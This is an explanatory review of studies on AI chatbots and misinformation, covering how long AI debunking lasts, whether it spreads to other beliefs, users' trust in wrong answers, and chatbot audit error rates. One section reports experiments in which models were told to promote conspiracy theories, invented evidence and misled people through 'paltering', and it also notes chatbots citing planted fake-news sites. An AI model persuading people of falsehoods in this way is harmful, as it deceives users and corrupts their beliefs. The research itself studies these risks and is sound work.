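No one has tested what happens when people encounter the false claim again weeks after the correction. Linegar and colleagues showed participants the rumours in the same session as the prebunking, while the arguments were fresh. Many believers are likely to hear the claim again, since about a quarter of participants in the newest experiment by Costello and colleagues said that most or all of the people close to them agreed with their theory. The dialogue still lowered these people's belief by 7.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, but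 this was measured immediately after the conversation, before they had gone back to friends and relatives who might defend the theory.

Repeated dialogues about a false belief are also untested. The nearest experiment is in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), in which an AI assistant subtly argued about universal basic income while people used it for ordinary purposes. Eight weeks of this had about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation. The researchers estimated that it would move only about 1% of votes (interval −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points). This suggests that the effects of weak persuasion do not simply add up over time. But the assistant hid its aim, so the result is weak evidence of what a second open conversation would do for someone whose old belief was returning.

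Sehgal and colleagues cite a more encouraging trial in Chinese schools. Parents who could consult a vaccine chatbot at any time for two weeks were substantially more likely than parents without it to book or obtain the HPV vaccine for their daughters. The trial measured vaccination rather than belief, and it did not separate the benefit of repeated conversations from the benefit of having a chatbot available at the right moment.

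A more direct test would have people discuss a false belief with an AI, then invite a random half of them back for another conversation after two weeks. If the effect fades as it did in the HPV trial, most of the fading would have happened by then.

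## Does an AI correction carry over to other claims, new events and people's own judgement?

Most of the AI dialogues described so far addressed one belief at a time. But people who believe one conspiracy theory often believe others, and new theories appear after shocking events. An AI correction would be much more useful if its effect extended beyond the claim it addressed.

An AI correction could carry over in three ways. It could weaken other beliefs the person already holds, an effect called spillover. It could make them less likely to believe a conspiracy theory about a future event. Or it could improve their discernment, so that they judge new claims better without the AI's help.

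Someone could change in one of these ways but not the others. A person who trusts official accounts more after a dialogue would probably doubt other conspiracy theories, including future ones, but would be no better at noticing a real cover-up. A person who has learned to look for other reports of a story might judge new stories better but keep all their old beliefs.

There is fairly good evidence that AI corrections carry over to other claims. The 2024 dialogues slightly reduced belief in theories the AI had not discussed, and the reduction was still there two months later. Effects on beliefs about new events and on people's own judgement are harder to study. Researchers who want to test the effect on new events have to wait for one to happen.

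### Theories that are only days old

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports two experiments that Costello and colleagues ran on conspiracy theories about shootings, each within days of the attack. The first followed the wounding of Donald Trump at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania, in July 2024, and the second followed the killing of Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist, at a university in Utah in September 2025. Within a week of the attack on Trump, half of Americans in a national survey had heard the claim that it was staged, and 11% believed it.

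These theories should be hard for an AI to debunk, because dialogues about older theories work mostly through evidence and reasoning, and here there was little evidence. Almost nothing was known about the Butler gunman's motives, and the AI's training data ended before either attack. The researchers therefore gave the AI a summary of the news in its instructions, with confirmed facts, claims that investigators had debunked, and questions that were still open. In the Kirk experiment the AI could also search the web.

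As in the 2024 study, participants rated an AI's summary of their own view. The researchers then randomly assigned half of them to have at least five rounds of debunking dialogue with Google's Gemini, a quarter to read 15 facts about the event with citations from news organisations, and a quarter to have the usual chat about cats and dogs.

| | Attempt on Trump | Killing of Charlie Kirk |
|---|---|---|
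| Believers | 472 | 1,042 |
| Days after the event | 3 to 11 | 6 to 8 |
| Fall in own belief, compared with the pet chat | 7.0 points (d = 0.38) | 7.5 points (d = 0.37) |
| Fall in own belief, compared with the fact list | 5.6 points | 6.5 points |
| Fall in belief in a cover-up, compared with the pet chat | 7.0 points | 7.5 points |
| Fall in belief in a cover-up, compared with the fact list | 3.2 points (p = 0.054) | 5.9 points |

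The effect on people's own beliefs was about half the size of the effect the 2024 study found for theories participants chose themselves. One reason may be that participants' beliefs were weaker to begin with. The researchers counted people as believers if another AI model judged their written view to be conspiratorial or possibly conspiratorial, and in the Trump experiment the "possibly" group rated the likelihood of a cover-up at only 48.5 on average.

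The fact list lowered people's own beliefs by only about 1 point more than the pet chat did, based on the difference between two rows of the table. In the HPV vaccine trial, by contrast, an official leaflet did as well as a chatbot. The fact list may have been a weaker comparison than a good article would be, because it stated facts without arguing from them or responding to people's reasons.

The AI argued differently when evidence was scarce. The researchers had a model classify each sentence the AI wrote, and the share that used facts and reasoning was 9.7 percentage points lower in the Trump dialogues than in dialogues about older theories. The AI more often urged caution while little was known, recommended credible sources, and asked questions. In the Kirk dialogues, where more was known about the gunman, it argued much as it did about older theories. The effects were nearly the same,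 which suggests that pointing out how little anyone knows can be persuasive too. But the researchers did not vary the strategies at random, so this is a guess.

Drop-out weakens the comparison between the debunking dialogue and the fact list in the Trump experiment. Thirty-two people left the dialogue before the end, compared with three in the pet chat and none in the fact-list group. The main analysis assumes that the people who left did not change their beliefs, but under worst-case assumptions about them, the researchers could not rule out that the dialogue was no better than the list. The result of the larger Kirk experiment holds up under the same test, even though the AI wrongly told 34 participants that Kirk was still alive, presumably because its training data predated his death.

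### The next attack

Two months after the Butler shooting, a gunman hid on Trump's property, and prosecutors charged him with attempted assassination. Four days later, Costello and colleagues began surveying people from their experiment about this second attempt. Of the believers, 270 (58%) took part.

People who had debated the first attempt with the AI were less suspicious about the second. Their odds of saying that only a powerful few would ever know the truth were 0.52 times those of everyone else (95% interval 0.31 to 0.84). The odds ratio for saying that the truth would be hidden from most people was 0.48.

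An odds ratio of 0.52 would mean that people who had the dialogue were about half as likely to take a conspiratorial view only if that view was rare. It probably wasn't, since everyone in this analysis had started with a conspiratorial view of the first attempt. If 60% of the control group held the view, to use a made-up figure, their odds would be 60 to 40, or 1.5. Multiplying by 0.52 gives odds of 0.78, which is a probability of 44%, so the dialogue would have made the view about a quarter less common.

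The second follow-up was larger, and the researchers preregistered its analysis. About two and a half weeks after Kirk's death, an attacker shot worshippers at a Latter-day Saints church in Grand Blanc Township, Michigan, and set fire to the building. Starting 11 days after that attack, 872 of the 1,042 believers answered questions about it. Those who had debated Kirk's death with the AI scored 0.5 points lower on conspiracy beliefs about the church attack than the others (interval from 3.3 lower to 2.4 higher), so there was no detectable effect.

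The same survey included questions about general conspiracy beliefs, such as the idea that small unknown groups control world politics. Participants who had the debunking dialogue scored 3.3 points lower on these, a difference that just reached statistical significance (p = 0.044). They were also slightly more likely to return for the survey, and returning may have depended on how their beliefs had changed. When the researchers reweighted the data from those who returned to correct for this, the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer significant.

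Costello and colleagues reasonably call these results "suggestive". A fall of 2 or 3 points is believable because it is close to the spillover in the 2024 study. But the survey had only about a 44% chance of detecting a true effect of 3 points. The small effect on general beliefs and the lack of one on the church attack are both compatible with slight carry-over or with none.

The researchers suggest that the dialogue did not affect views of the church attack because fewer people held conspiracy beliefs about it. The average was 48, compared with 63 for Kirk's death. Carry-over may also depend on how similar the events are. The two attempts on Trump had the same target and raised the same questions about how a gunman got so close, so an argument about the first would often apply to the second. A church attack in Michigan has much less in common with the killing of an activist in Utah. The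 questions also differed. In the Trump follow-up, participants said whether the truth would stay hidden, which people could believe without a theory of what happened.

The researchers also used the regression on individual changes to estimate how much of each person's change of mind about Kirk showed up in their later answers. The estimates were 12% for beliefs about the church attack and 19% for general conspiracy beliefs. These are weaker evidence than they appear, because the later answers concern different claims. For example, someone might carelessly rate a Kirk theory 90, rate it 60 after the pet chat, and rate another theory 60 a month later. The regression would count this as a 30-point fall that carried over completely, even though nothing had changed the person's mind.

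Nobody in the control groups had debated Kirk's death with an AI, yet their estimates were at least as high as the dialogue group's, at 26% for the church attack and 20% for general beliefs, though very imprecise. Costello and colleagues expected something like this because they think any change of mind should partly last, whatever caused it. The same pattern would appear if both ratings simply reflected how suspicious a person generally is. The group comparisons are therefore the better guide to the dialogue's effect, and they show an effect after one event but not the other.

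### A month of judging headlines with an AI

None of these surveys measured how well people tell true claims from false ones, because every question was about a conspiracy theory. To measure that, researchers have to include true claims and test people without the AI.

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, did this over a month. Participants from the United States and Britain judged whether news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. The fakes came from AI image and text generators. One showed fictitious violent clashes over same-sex marriage in San Francisco.

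Participants completed three sessions two weeks apart. In each, they judged four items alone, two real and two fake. They then discussed each item with GPT-4o for up to nine rounds and judged it again. GPT-4o could search the web and examine the pictures, and the researchers had told it to persuade people who were wrong and reassure those who were right. Finally, participants judged four new items without the AI.

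Accuracy rose by an average of 21.3 percentage points with the AI. People who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations, and those who started with the right one almost always kept it. This is close to a best case, because the researchers had removed six of their original 55 items after the AI misjudged them.

When participants judged new items on their own after the conversations, their accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower in the last session than in the first. The whole decline came from fake items, and accuracy on real items hardly changed. Rani and colleagues conclude that the AI may degrade people's ability to detect misinformation in the long run.

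### Did the AI make people worse?

The study had no group that judged the same items over the same month without an AI, as Rani and colleagues acknowledge, so anything else that changed between the sessions could explain the decline. Participants might have become bored, or put in less effort once they knew the routine. Each new set of items also came at the end of a 40-minute session, after four long conversations, so tiredness, which the researchers also mention, is a plausible cause.

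The drop in accuracy on fakes could also reflect differences in difficulty between items. The 49 items were spread over the study, and each person judged only two new fakes per session. If the last session happened to contain several unusually convincing fake pictures, accuracy would fall on fakes but not on real items, as the researchers found. Their statistical model adjusts for differences between participants but not between items.

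The sample was also small. Of 105 recruits, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded ten who failed attention checks, leaving 67. The reported test implies a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 24 points for the decline, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the interval does not account for item difficulty. The paper reports 1,512 ratings for each phase, which is hard to reconcile with the design, since 67 people judging four items in three sessions would make 804.

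The judgements people made at the start of each session are a better measure of lasting skill, because two weeks had passed since they last used the AI. These fell by 6.8 points between the first session and the last, but the interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7, so the study does not show that people lost skill. A rough calculation from the published intervals also suggests that the difference between this decline and the larger one after AI use could be due to chance.

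The title's other claim, that the dialogues "build no lasting discernment skills", has better support. After two sessions with an AI that was nearly always right, people were no better at judging items without its help. If the items were about equally hard, a gain of more than a couple of points is unlikely. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, which, unlike this study, had a control group, supports the same conclusion for its American participants.

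Rani and colleagues find further signs of dependence in the conversations. The share of participants' messages that contained phrases of agreement rose from 20.9% to 28.5%, while the share that showed signs of independent thinking stayed at about 7%. But the AI was right almost every time, so agreeing with it more often was sensible. The researchers also sorted participants into five types based on what they wrote about the AI, including 14 who were becoming dependent and eight who were becoming sceptical. The types are loosely defined, because the paper quotes the same words from the same participant as an example of both the dependent and the sceptical type.

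Dependence is still a reasonable worry. Rani and colleagues cite an observational study in which doctors got worse at finding cancer on their own after using an AI tool to help find it. But people who expect help may look less carefully, which would explain the drop right after AI use as well as a lost skill would. The difference matters because people can start looking carefully again as soon as they know they won't have help.

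### Knowing the answer and knowing how to check

In one set of findings, a conversation with an AI left people slightly less prone to conspiracy theories months later, and in the other it left them no better at spotting fakes. The two can both be true, because learning that a claim is false is different from learning how to find out whether one is.

If the AI tells someone that the picture of clashes in San Francisco is fake because no news organisation reported them, that person learns something lasting about that one picture. What the AI said about San Francisco won't help them judge a later picture of a courtroom or a flood. They might have learned to search for other reports, as one participant in the study said he had, but that habit helps little if people judge by looking at a headline and a picture, as many in the study probably did.

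Conspiracy theories have more in common with one another than news pictures do. Many assume that a large group can keep a secret for years, or that an unexplained detail proves a plot, so an argument against one theory partly applies to others. This could explain why belief in theories that weren't discussed falls a little even if people's general ability to judge news stays the same.

The small fall in other conspiracy beliefs could also be a general lowering of ratings, like the one Meyer and colleagues found in ordinary beliefs about food. Surveys that include only false claims cannot distinguish such a lowering from better judgement.

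### Can an AI teach people to check?

The chatbot in the month-long study was instructed to persuade, so dialogue may still be able to teach even though this chatbot failed to. There are hints in the data that asking questions would work better. When the AI asked guiding questions, such as which details the participant could verify, people did slightly worse on fakes during the conversation and better on new ones afterwards (r = 0.29, p = 0.047). However, the researchers tested many such correlations, and some would reach p < 0.05 by chance. The AI also chose its questions in response to each participant, so careful people may have been asked more guiding questions.

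Better evidence that the design matters comes from a subject other than news. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of explanation in an experiment with 628 people. One justified the AI's choice. The other predicted what the person would probably choose and explained how the AI's choice differed. People who got the second kind made better decisions on their own afterwards, and their decisions with the AI were no less accurate. Participants already tell a debunking chatbot what they think, so it could easily give the second kind of explanation.

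Teaching people to recognise manipulation without dialogue has had mixed results. Much of this work uses inoculation, which shows people weakened examples of misleading techniques so that they resist those techniques later. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 participants in which inoculation improved discernment. It also cites five studies in which people learned to recognise emotional manipulation but became no better at telling true from false, unless the researchers also reminded them to think about accuracy. That makes sense, because many true stories are also written to frighten people.

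Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tried to deal with this problem. They used AI to identify persuasion strategies, such as appeals to fear and borrowed authority, in 214,646 fact-checked claims. In an experiment with 749 American adults, some read about the strategies, practised spotting them in three claims with feedback, and read a reminder that a claim that uses one is not necessarily false. They then rated 20 claims, 13 of them false, on a seven-point scale.

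The gap between their ratings of true and false claims was 0.23 points wider than among people who got no briefing, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap was 0.42 points wider (interval 0.03 to 0.80) on claims about subjects they found unfamiliar, and it hardly changed on familiar ones. Belief in true claims was the same in every group, so the briefing did not make people cynical. This pattern is what a checking skill should produce, since people don't need one when they already know the facts. But the gain was small, and the experiment does not show whether it lasts.

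Research on dialogues designed to teach is at an earlier stage. According to the University of Oulu's *AI chatbot shows promise in combating health misinformation*, 65 people tried Forty, a chatbot that acts as a debate partner. It raised their resilience to health misinformation more than reading educational material or writing essays did, but the researchers do not know why. Discernment also requires accepting true claims, and a person who becomes more resilient to misinformation can become harder to persuade of true claims as well.

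Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*, built a tutor that debates flawed arguments from American presidential debates. It first identifies what is missing from the learner's reasoning. If the learner gives no evidence, the tutor asks for some, and if the evidence does not support the conclusion, it questions the assumption that connects them. It refutes the learner's argument only once that argument is complete. Debunking chatbots, by contrast, open with counterevidence.

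Twenty people debated with this tutor and with an ordinary chatbot, and rated the tutor as more helpful for understanding fallacies (4.15 against 3.35 out of 5). The evaluation relied on such ratings, which may be a poor substitute for a test of whether people could spot a fallacy in a new text by themselves, and it included no such test. In the month-long study, 18 of the 67 participants started out sceptical and came to believe that the AI was teaching them to identify false information, while the group's accuracy on new items was falling.

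## What happens when the AI is wrong or is told to mislead?

In the month-long study of news items, agreeing with the AI was sensible because the researchers had removed the items it misjudged. People who ask a chatbot about a rumour don't have that protection, since the chatbot may be mistaken or someone may have instructed it to argue for a falsehood. The detailed, relevant evidence that makes AI corrections persuasive could then persuade people of something false.

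### How much to trust a chatbot's verdict

Calibrated trust means relying on a source as much as its accuracy warrants, and less where it tends to err. Suppose someone judging whether 100 claims are true gets 65 right alone, while an AI gets 85 right (invented numbers). If they always adopt the AI's verdict, they get 85 right, a gain of 20.

If the person and the AI err independently, adopting the AI's verdicts corrects 0.85 × 35, or about 30, of the person's 35 errors. But it also introduces 0.15 × 65, or about 10, errors on the 65 claims the person would have judged correctly. So the person would have avoided about 10 of the 15 remaining errors without the AI.

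The average gain hides these new errors because it is 20 however the errors overlap. If the AI erred only on claims that the person also gets wrong, deferring to it would correct 20 errors and create none. If it erred only on claims that the person gets right, deferring would correct 35 and create 15. Readers cannot distinguish these cases from average accuracy alone. The difference matters a great deal to a patient whom a chatbot talks out of a correct belief about a treatment.

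Someone who knows where the AI errs can do better than someone who always defers to it. Suppose 20 of 100 claims concern breaking news, and the AI gets only 10 of those right but 75 of the other 80. A person who is right 65% of the time on both kinds of claim would get 85 right by always deferring, and 88 by deferring on everything except breaking news.

| Judging 100 claims (invented numbers) | Errors repaired | New errors | Claims judged correctly |
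|---|---|---|---|
| Without the AI | 0 | 0 | 65 |
| Always adopting the AI's verdict | 30 | 10 | 85 |
| Adopting it except on breaking news | 26 | 3 | 88 |

Most users don't have this knowledge, and they may not acquire it by using a chatbot. YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding* reports that, among people who use AI to gather facts, 35% of those who rarely or never notice it inventing things rate chatbots 6 or more out of 10 for trust, compared with 21% of those who notice it often. One in nine of those who look up facts with AI every day say they have never caught it inventing things. Some of them may be lucky, but people who trust a chatbot probably check it less, so they find fewer errors and have no reason to trust it less.

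According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, the Open Data Institute found that people tend to follow wrong advice from automated systems because they overlook signs of an error or think the system's judgement is better than their own.

### ChatGPT's verdicts on 40 headlines

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) is an early test of how people respond to an AI's mistakes. Its 2,159 American participants saw 40 real political headlines, half of them true. About half said whether they believed each headline, and the others said whether they would share it. Some saw no fact-check, some saw ChatGPT's fact-check below every headline, and some could click a button to see it.

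The researchers used ChatGPT 3.5 in March 2023, without web search. It labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines false and gave uncertain answers on the other two. It did much worse on the 20 true headlines, labeling three true and four false and giving uncertain answers on the other 13.

Seeing these answers did not improve discernment, the share of true headlines people believed minus the share of false headlines they believed. Discernment was 4.5 percentage points lower among people who always saw ChatGPT's answer than among those who saw no fact-check (95% interval from 10.0 lower to 0.9 higher). Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT had called false fell by 12.8 points. Belief in the two false headlines for which its answers were uncertain rose by 9.1 points, and willingness to share them rose by 9.8. The only benefit was that people became 11.1 points more willing to share the true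 headlines it had judged correctly.

ChatGPT's uncertain answers increased belief, but in the study of left- and right-leaning bots by He and colleagues, a verdict of "unverifiable" lowered trust in false headlines. The wording may explain the difference. ChatGPT's uncertain answers often began by saying that the claim was possible, which a reader could take as mild support, whereas "unverifiable" after a web search suggests that nobody could find any evidence. The increase in belief rests on only two headlines, and its interval runs from 1.7 to 16.4 points, so the true increase could be much smaller than the estimate.

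Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18.1 points in the same study, but the comparison with ChatGPT favors them. One of the researchers wrote them knowing which headlines were true, so they were always right and never expressed uncertainty. The group that saw them also took part a year later than the others. Most of that group's improvement came from greater belief in true headlines, where ChatGPT was little help. Belief in false headlines hardly changed even after a human fact-check.

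When people could choose whether to see ChatGPT's answers, about half opened nearly all of them and the rest opened only a few. People were 29 points more likely to believe a false headline when they had looked at ChatGPT's answer than when they had not, even though the answer correctly called the headline false. The researchers did not assign anyone to look, so the answers probably did not cause this belief. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that some people had already made up their minds and wanted to confirm their view or see whether the AI was wrong.

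Newer models are much more accurate than ChatGPT 3.5, so they give fewer harmful verdicts. But in tests by He and colleagues, people still followed newer bots when the bots were wrong, so the added accuracy doesn't make users any better at spotting harmful verdicts.

### A chatty style and wrong health advice

Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar (2026) tested whether a conversational style makes wrong answers more believable. McVerry (2026) describes the experiment for Penn State University in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. The researchers told 477 people they were helping to test an AI health assistant. Each person chose a question from a list, and either a highly conversational chatbot or a less conversational one gave them incorrect information, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

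The conversational chatbot's answers seemed more credible, even when absurd. Liao and Sundar explain this by a "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines lack human intuition and subjective judgement. A chatbot that converses like a person weakens this assumption and some of the useful suspicion that comes with it.

In the conspiracy dialogues, friendliness without evidence persuaded few believers, which seems to conflict with the health study. But those participants were defending a belief they already held and had several rounds to object. People in the health study asked one question, perhaps often about something they had no view on, and had little to judge the answer by except how it sounded.

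The researchers also tested three ways to help people check the answer. One group saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, one had to click a button that checked the answer before they could go on, and one could choose whether to click it. The icon did not reduce trust, which fell only among people who clicked the button. Nearly half of those given the choice clicked it.

People who already doubted the answer had more reason to click and check it, which may explain part of that result. The warning icon is the easiest of the three tools to add, so its failure is discouraging. Because the experiment gave everyone wrong information, it shows that checking can lower trust in wrong answers but not whether it preserves trust in correct ones, which calibrated trust also requires.

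### An AI that argues for a conspiracy theory

In the studies discussed so far, the chatbots were wrong by accident or because researchers scripted a wrong answer. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, instructed AI models to promote false beliefs in live dialogues. Their four experiments had 3,996 American participants. The team included the three researchers behind the 2024 debunking study.

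Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers admitted only people who rated it between 25 and 75. Testing debunking on committed believers and promotion on committed sceptics would have made it hard to separate the effect of the argument's direction from other differences between the two groups. The researchers randomly assigned each person to an AI that argued either for or against the theory. They allowed both versions to invent evidence, except in the third experiment.

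| AI model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | Share of conversations in which it promoted the theory as instructed | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without its usual safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 97% | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 97% | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only true claims | 4.6 | 11.0 | 85% | 5.9% |
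| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 97% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88% | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 94% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | – | 21% | 3.6% |

In the first experiment, with 1,092 people, the AI raised belief by 13.6 points and lowered it by 12.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The standard GPT-4o did about as well in both directions, so its ordinary safeguards made no detectable difference. On average, the AI was no better at changing minds when it argued for the truth.

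The experiments had no control group, so a general drift in ratings could have inflated one effect and hidden part of the other. Such a drift would not affect the gap of nearly 26 points between the groups.

Debunking produced large shifts in belief more often than promotion did, a difference that the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Promotion more often produced a small shift, leaving people thinking that the theory might have some truth to it.

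Participants rated the promoting AI's arguments as stronger than the debunking AI's (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5). They also found it more informative, less adversarial and no more biased. Their trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after promotion and by 0.37 after debunking. The difference is small, and it was only marginally significant when the researchers repeated the experiment with the standard model. In one sentence, the article reports the opposite result for all four experiments pooled, with better ratings and more trust after debunking, which conflicts with its abstract. The safer conclusion is that being misled did not reduce people's trust.

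Participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so the promoting AI made a pleasant impression by agreeing with their suspicions and giving them new reasons for them, while the debunking AI told them they were mistaken. Someone who judged the two chatbots by how helpful the conversation felt would believe the wrong one.

People who trusted AI more also changed their beliefs more, whichever side it argued. The researchers estimated how far the AI could shift each participant's belief by comparing the predicted results of promotion and debunking. This range was 5.4 points wider for each standard deviation increase in trust in AI and 4.2 points narrower for each standard deviation increase in AI use, so frequent users were harder to persuade. Politics, age and religion made no reliable difference. These are correlations, but they suggest that a campaign to raise trust in AI would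 make false messages more persuasive along with true ones.

### Telling the AI to use only true claims

In the third experiment, the researchers no longer let GPT-4o invent evidence and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Promotion then raised belief by 4.6 points instead of 11.9, while debunking worked about as well as before. The researchers did not preregister this experiment separately, but they changed only the instruction.

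Costello and colleagues attribute the weaker effect largely to conversations in which the AI stopped cooperating. In 14.8% of the promoting conversations, it did not argue for the theory, and it often argued against it once it began presenting accurate facts. Those conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. But even when the AI cooperated, its effect was 64% of the standard model's. By a rough calculation from these figures, the two causes contributed about equally to the weaker effect.

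Even so, among the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, promotion raised belief by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. An AI can mislead with true statements by leaving out context or placing two facts side by side so that they seem connected, which the researchers call "paltering". Checking each claim separately, as was done for the 2024 debunker, does not catch this kind of deception.

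The fourth experiment compared newer models with their developers' default safeguards. GPT-5.2 behaved as if it already had the truthfulness instruction. When told to promote a theory, it argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%, so people assigned to be misled ended up believing the theory 14.0 points less. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied. Claude made false claims less than half as often as Gemini or Grok but raised belief at least as much, which again suggests that an AI does not need to make many false claims to persuade people.

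Developers can therefore build a capable model that resists this kind of misuse, but three of the four had not done so. The result applies to particular versions of these models, and the next release may behave differently. People can also run a model with its safeguards removed.

### Undoing the damage

Everyone who had heard an AI promote a theory then learned that the AI might have used false information. They then talked with another AI, which had the full transcript of the first conversation and rebutted each false claim. One participant had initially been 49% sure that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. Their certainty rose to 99% after talking with the promoting AI and fell to 10% after the correction.

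In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points on average, leaving it 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, it lowered belief by 15.4 points, leaving it 3.2 points below the start. The researchers say that the correction "more than undid" the harm, which is true relative to the starting point. But people who had only heard the case against their theory ended 12.1 points below their starting point in the first experiment and 12.9 in the second, so their overall drop in belief was about 6 to 10 points larger than that of people who were misled and then corrected.

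This was also close to the best possible correction, because it came within minutes, addressed the exact false claims the person had heard, and began with an admission that the AI had probably deceived them. Someone misled at home would have none of these advantages. Corrections of ordinary misinformation work less well once time has passed or people have heard the claim repeatedly, and the same may be true of misinformation from an AI.

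The researchers measured both effects in one session, so they don't know how long either lasts. They can't ethically leave people misled for two months to find out. If beliefs last because people remember detailed evidence, false evidence from an AI might have as lasting an effect as true evidence.

### What people would post

In the fourth experiment, 1,272 participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to share it. The researchers counted a post as shared if this rating was above 50, and used AI models to judge which side each post supported.

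After debunking, the share of people who would post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. In the promotion condition, the share who would post in favour rose by only 8.8 points after people talked to Claude and 8.5 after Grok, neither quite statistically significant, and it did not detectably change after Gemini. It fell by 20.8 points after GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theory.

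In conversations where the AI followed its instructions, debunking changed posts about three times as much as promotion did. The article also gives a ratio of 28 to 1 for all conversations, but that figure includes GPT-5.2's refusals, so it is a poor measure of how people respond to a persuasive falsehood.

One explanation is that sharing a doubtful theory can damage a person's reputation, so people want to be surer before they post than before they privately raise their estimate. The gap between debunking and promotion remained even among people whose belief had not moved in the direction the AI argued, which is consistent with this explanation. This is encouraging, because false claims spread when people share them. But the posts were hypothetical ones in a paid survey, and participants may have imagined a general audience. Someone who posts in a group where everybody already believes the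 theory risks little by agreeing.

### How often everyday chatbots are wrong

Everyday chatbots are not instructed to debunk or to mislead, and recent audits of them report very different failure rates because testers ask different questions and define failure differently. According to Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters found a significant problem in 45% of more than 3,000 answers about the news. Poor sourcing affected 31% of answers, factual inaccuracy 20%, and missing context 14%. DW, a German broadcaster that took part, therefore overstated the result when it reported that assistants misrepresent the news 45% of the time.

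Election questions seem harder. News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI, which put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Of the answers about elections, 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and nearly 36% contained at least one factual error. By that last measure, a long answer with one wrong date counts the same as an answer that gets the main point wrong.

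Health answers have similar weaknesses. BMJ's *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete* (2026) reports that half of the answers from five chatbots were "somewhat" or "highly" problematic. The researchers chose subjects prone to misinformation. They tested the chatbots in February 2025, so the models are now old.

None of these figures measures how often a chatbot accepts a false claim that a user asks about. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tests this more directly by asking chatbots about known falsehoods. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that ten leading chatbots repeated the falsehoods 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier.

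The increase came largely from chatbots guessing instead of declining to answer. According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, chatbots declined to answer 31% of the prompts in 2024 and none in 2025. If every other answer was a successful debunking, the debunking rate also rose, from 51% (100 − 18 − 31) to 65% (100 − 35). Among answered prompts, the share with a falsehood rose from 26% (18/69) to 35%, well short of doubling. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) similarly reports that web access and fewer refusals made chatbots more accurate on some prompts but led them to spread falsehoods on others.

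Whether a chatbot should guess or decline to answer depends on what users do when it declines. Someone who gets no answer keeps their old belief and may look elsewhere, while someone who gets a confident guess can't tell that the chatbot would have refused a year earlier. A user with calibrated trust would want the chatbot to say which answers are guesses, but ChatGPT's vague expressions of uncertainty in the headline study show that the wording matters.

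The chatbots also differed greatly. The Decoder lists rates for August 2025 ranging from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's model, with Gemini at about 17% and ChatGPT at 40%. All the rates are multiples of 1/30, which suggests that each chatbot was tested on about 30 prompts, so a single prompt would change a score by more than 3 percentage points. But a few prompts can't explain a gap between 10% and 40%, so "AI" is too broad a category to trust or distrust as a whole.

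NewsGuard's newer test covers false claims that favour China. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that ten Western chatbots failed to debunk these claims 24% of the time, compared with 53% for seven Chinese ones. The Chinese chatbots had a higher failure rate mainly because they often declined to answer questions on subjects Beijing considers sensitive. This test counts a refusal as a failure, so its 24% is not comparable with the 35% from 2025 and does not show that chatbots have improved.

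NewsGuard also found that chatbots failed more often in Mandarin (33%) than in English (24%) when tested on the same claims. When asked how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, Microsoft's Copilot cited a site from a network of fake news outlets. A chatbot that searches the web can be wrong because someone has planted a falsehood on a site it finds.

NewsGuard's error rates are probably higher than those ordinary users encounter. According to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, the testers pose as innocent users, users who ask leading questions, and users who are deliberately trying to produce propaganda. Leading questions are still realistic for this subject, because believers seldom ask about a conspiracy theory in neutral terms.

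Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. The questions covered subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods around the more sensitive civic questions. Most commonly, the chatbots presented out-of-date facts as current, or rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied throughout it. Some chatbots also changed their answers from day to day, so people who check the same claim on different days may get different verdicts.

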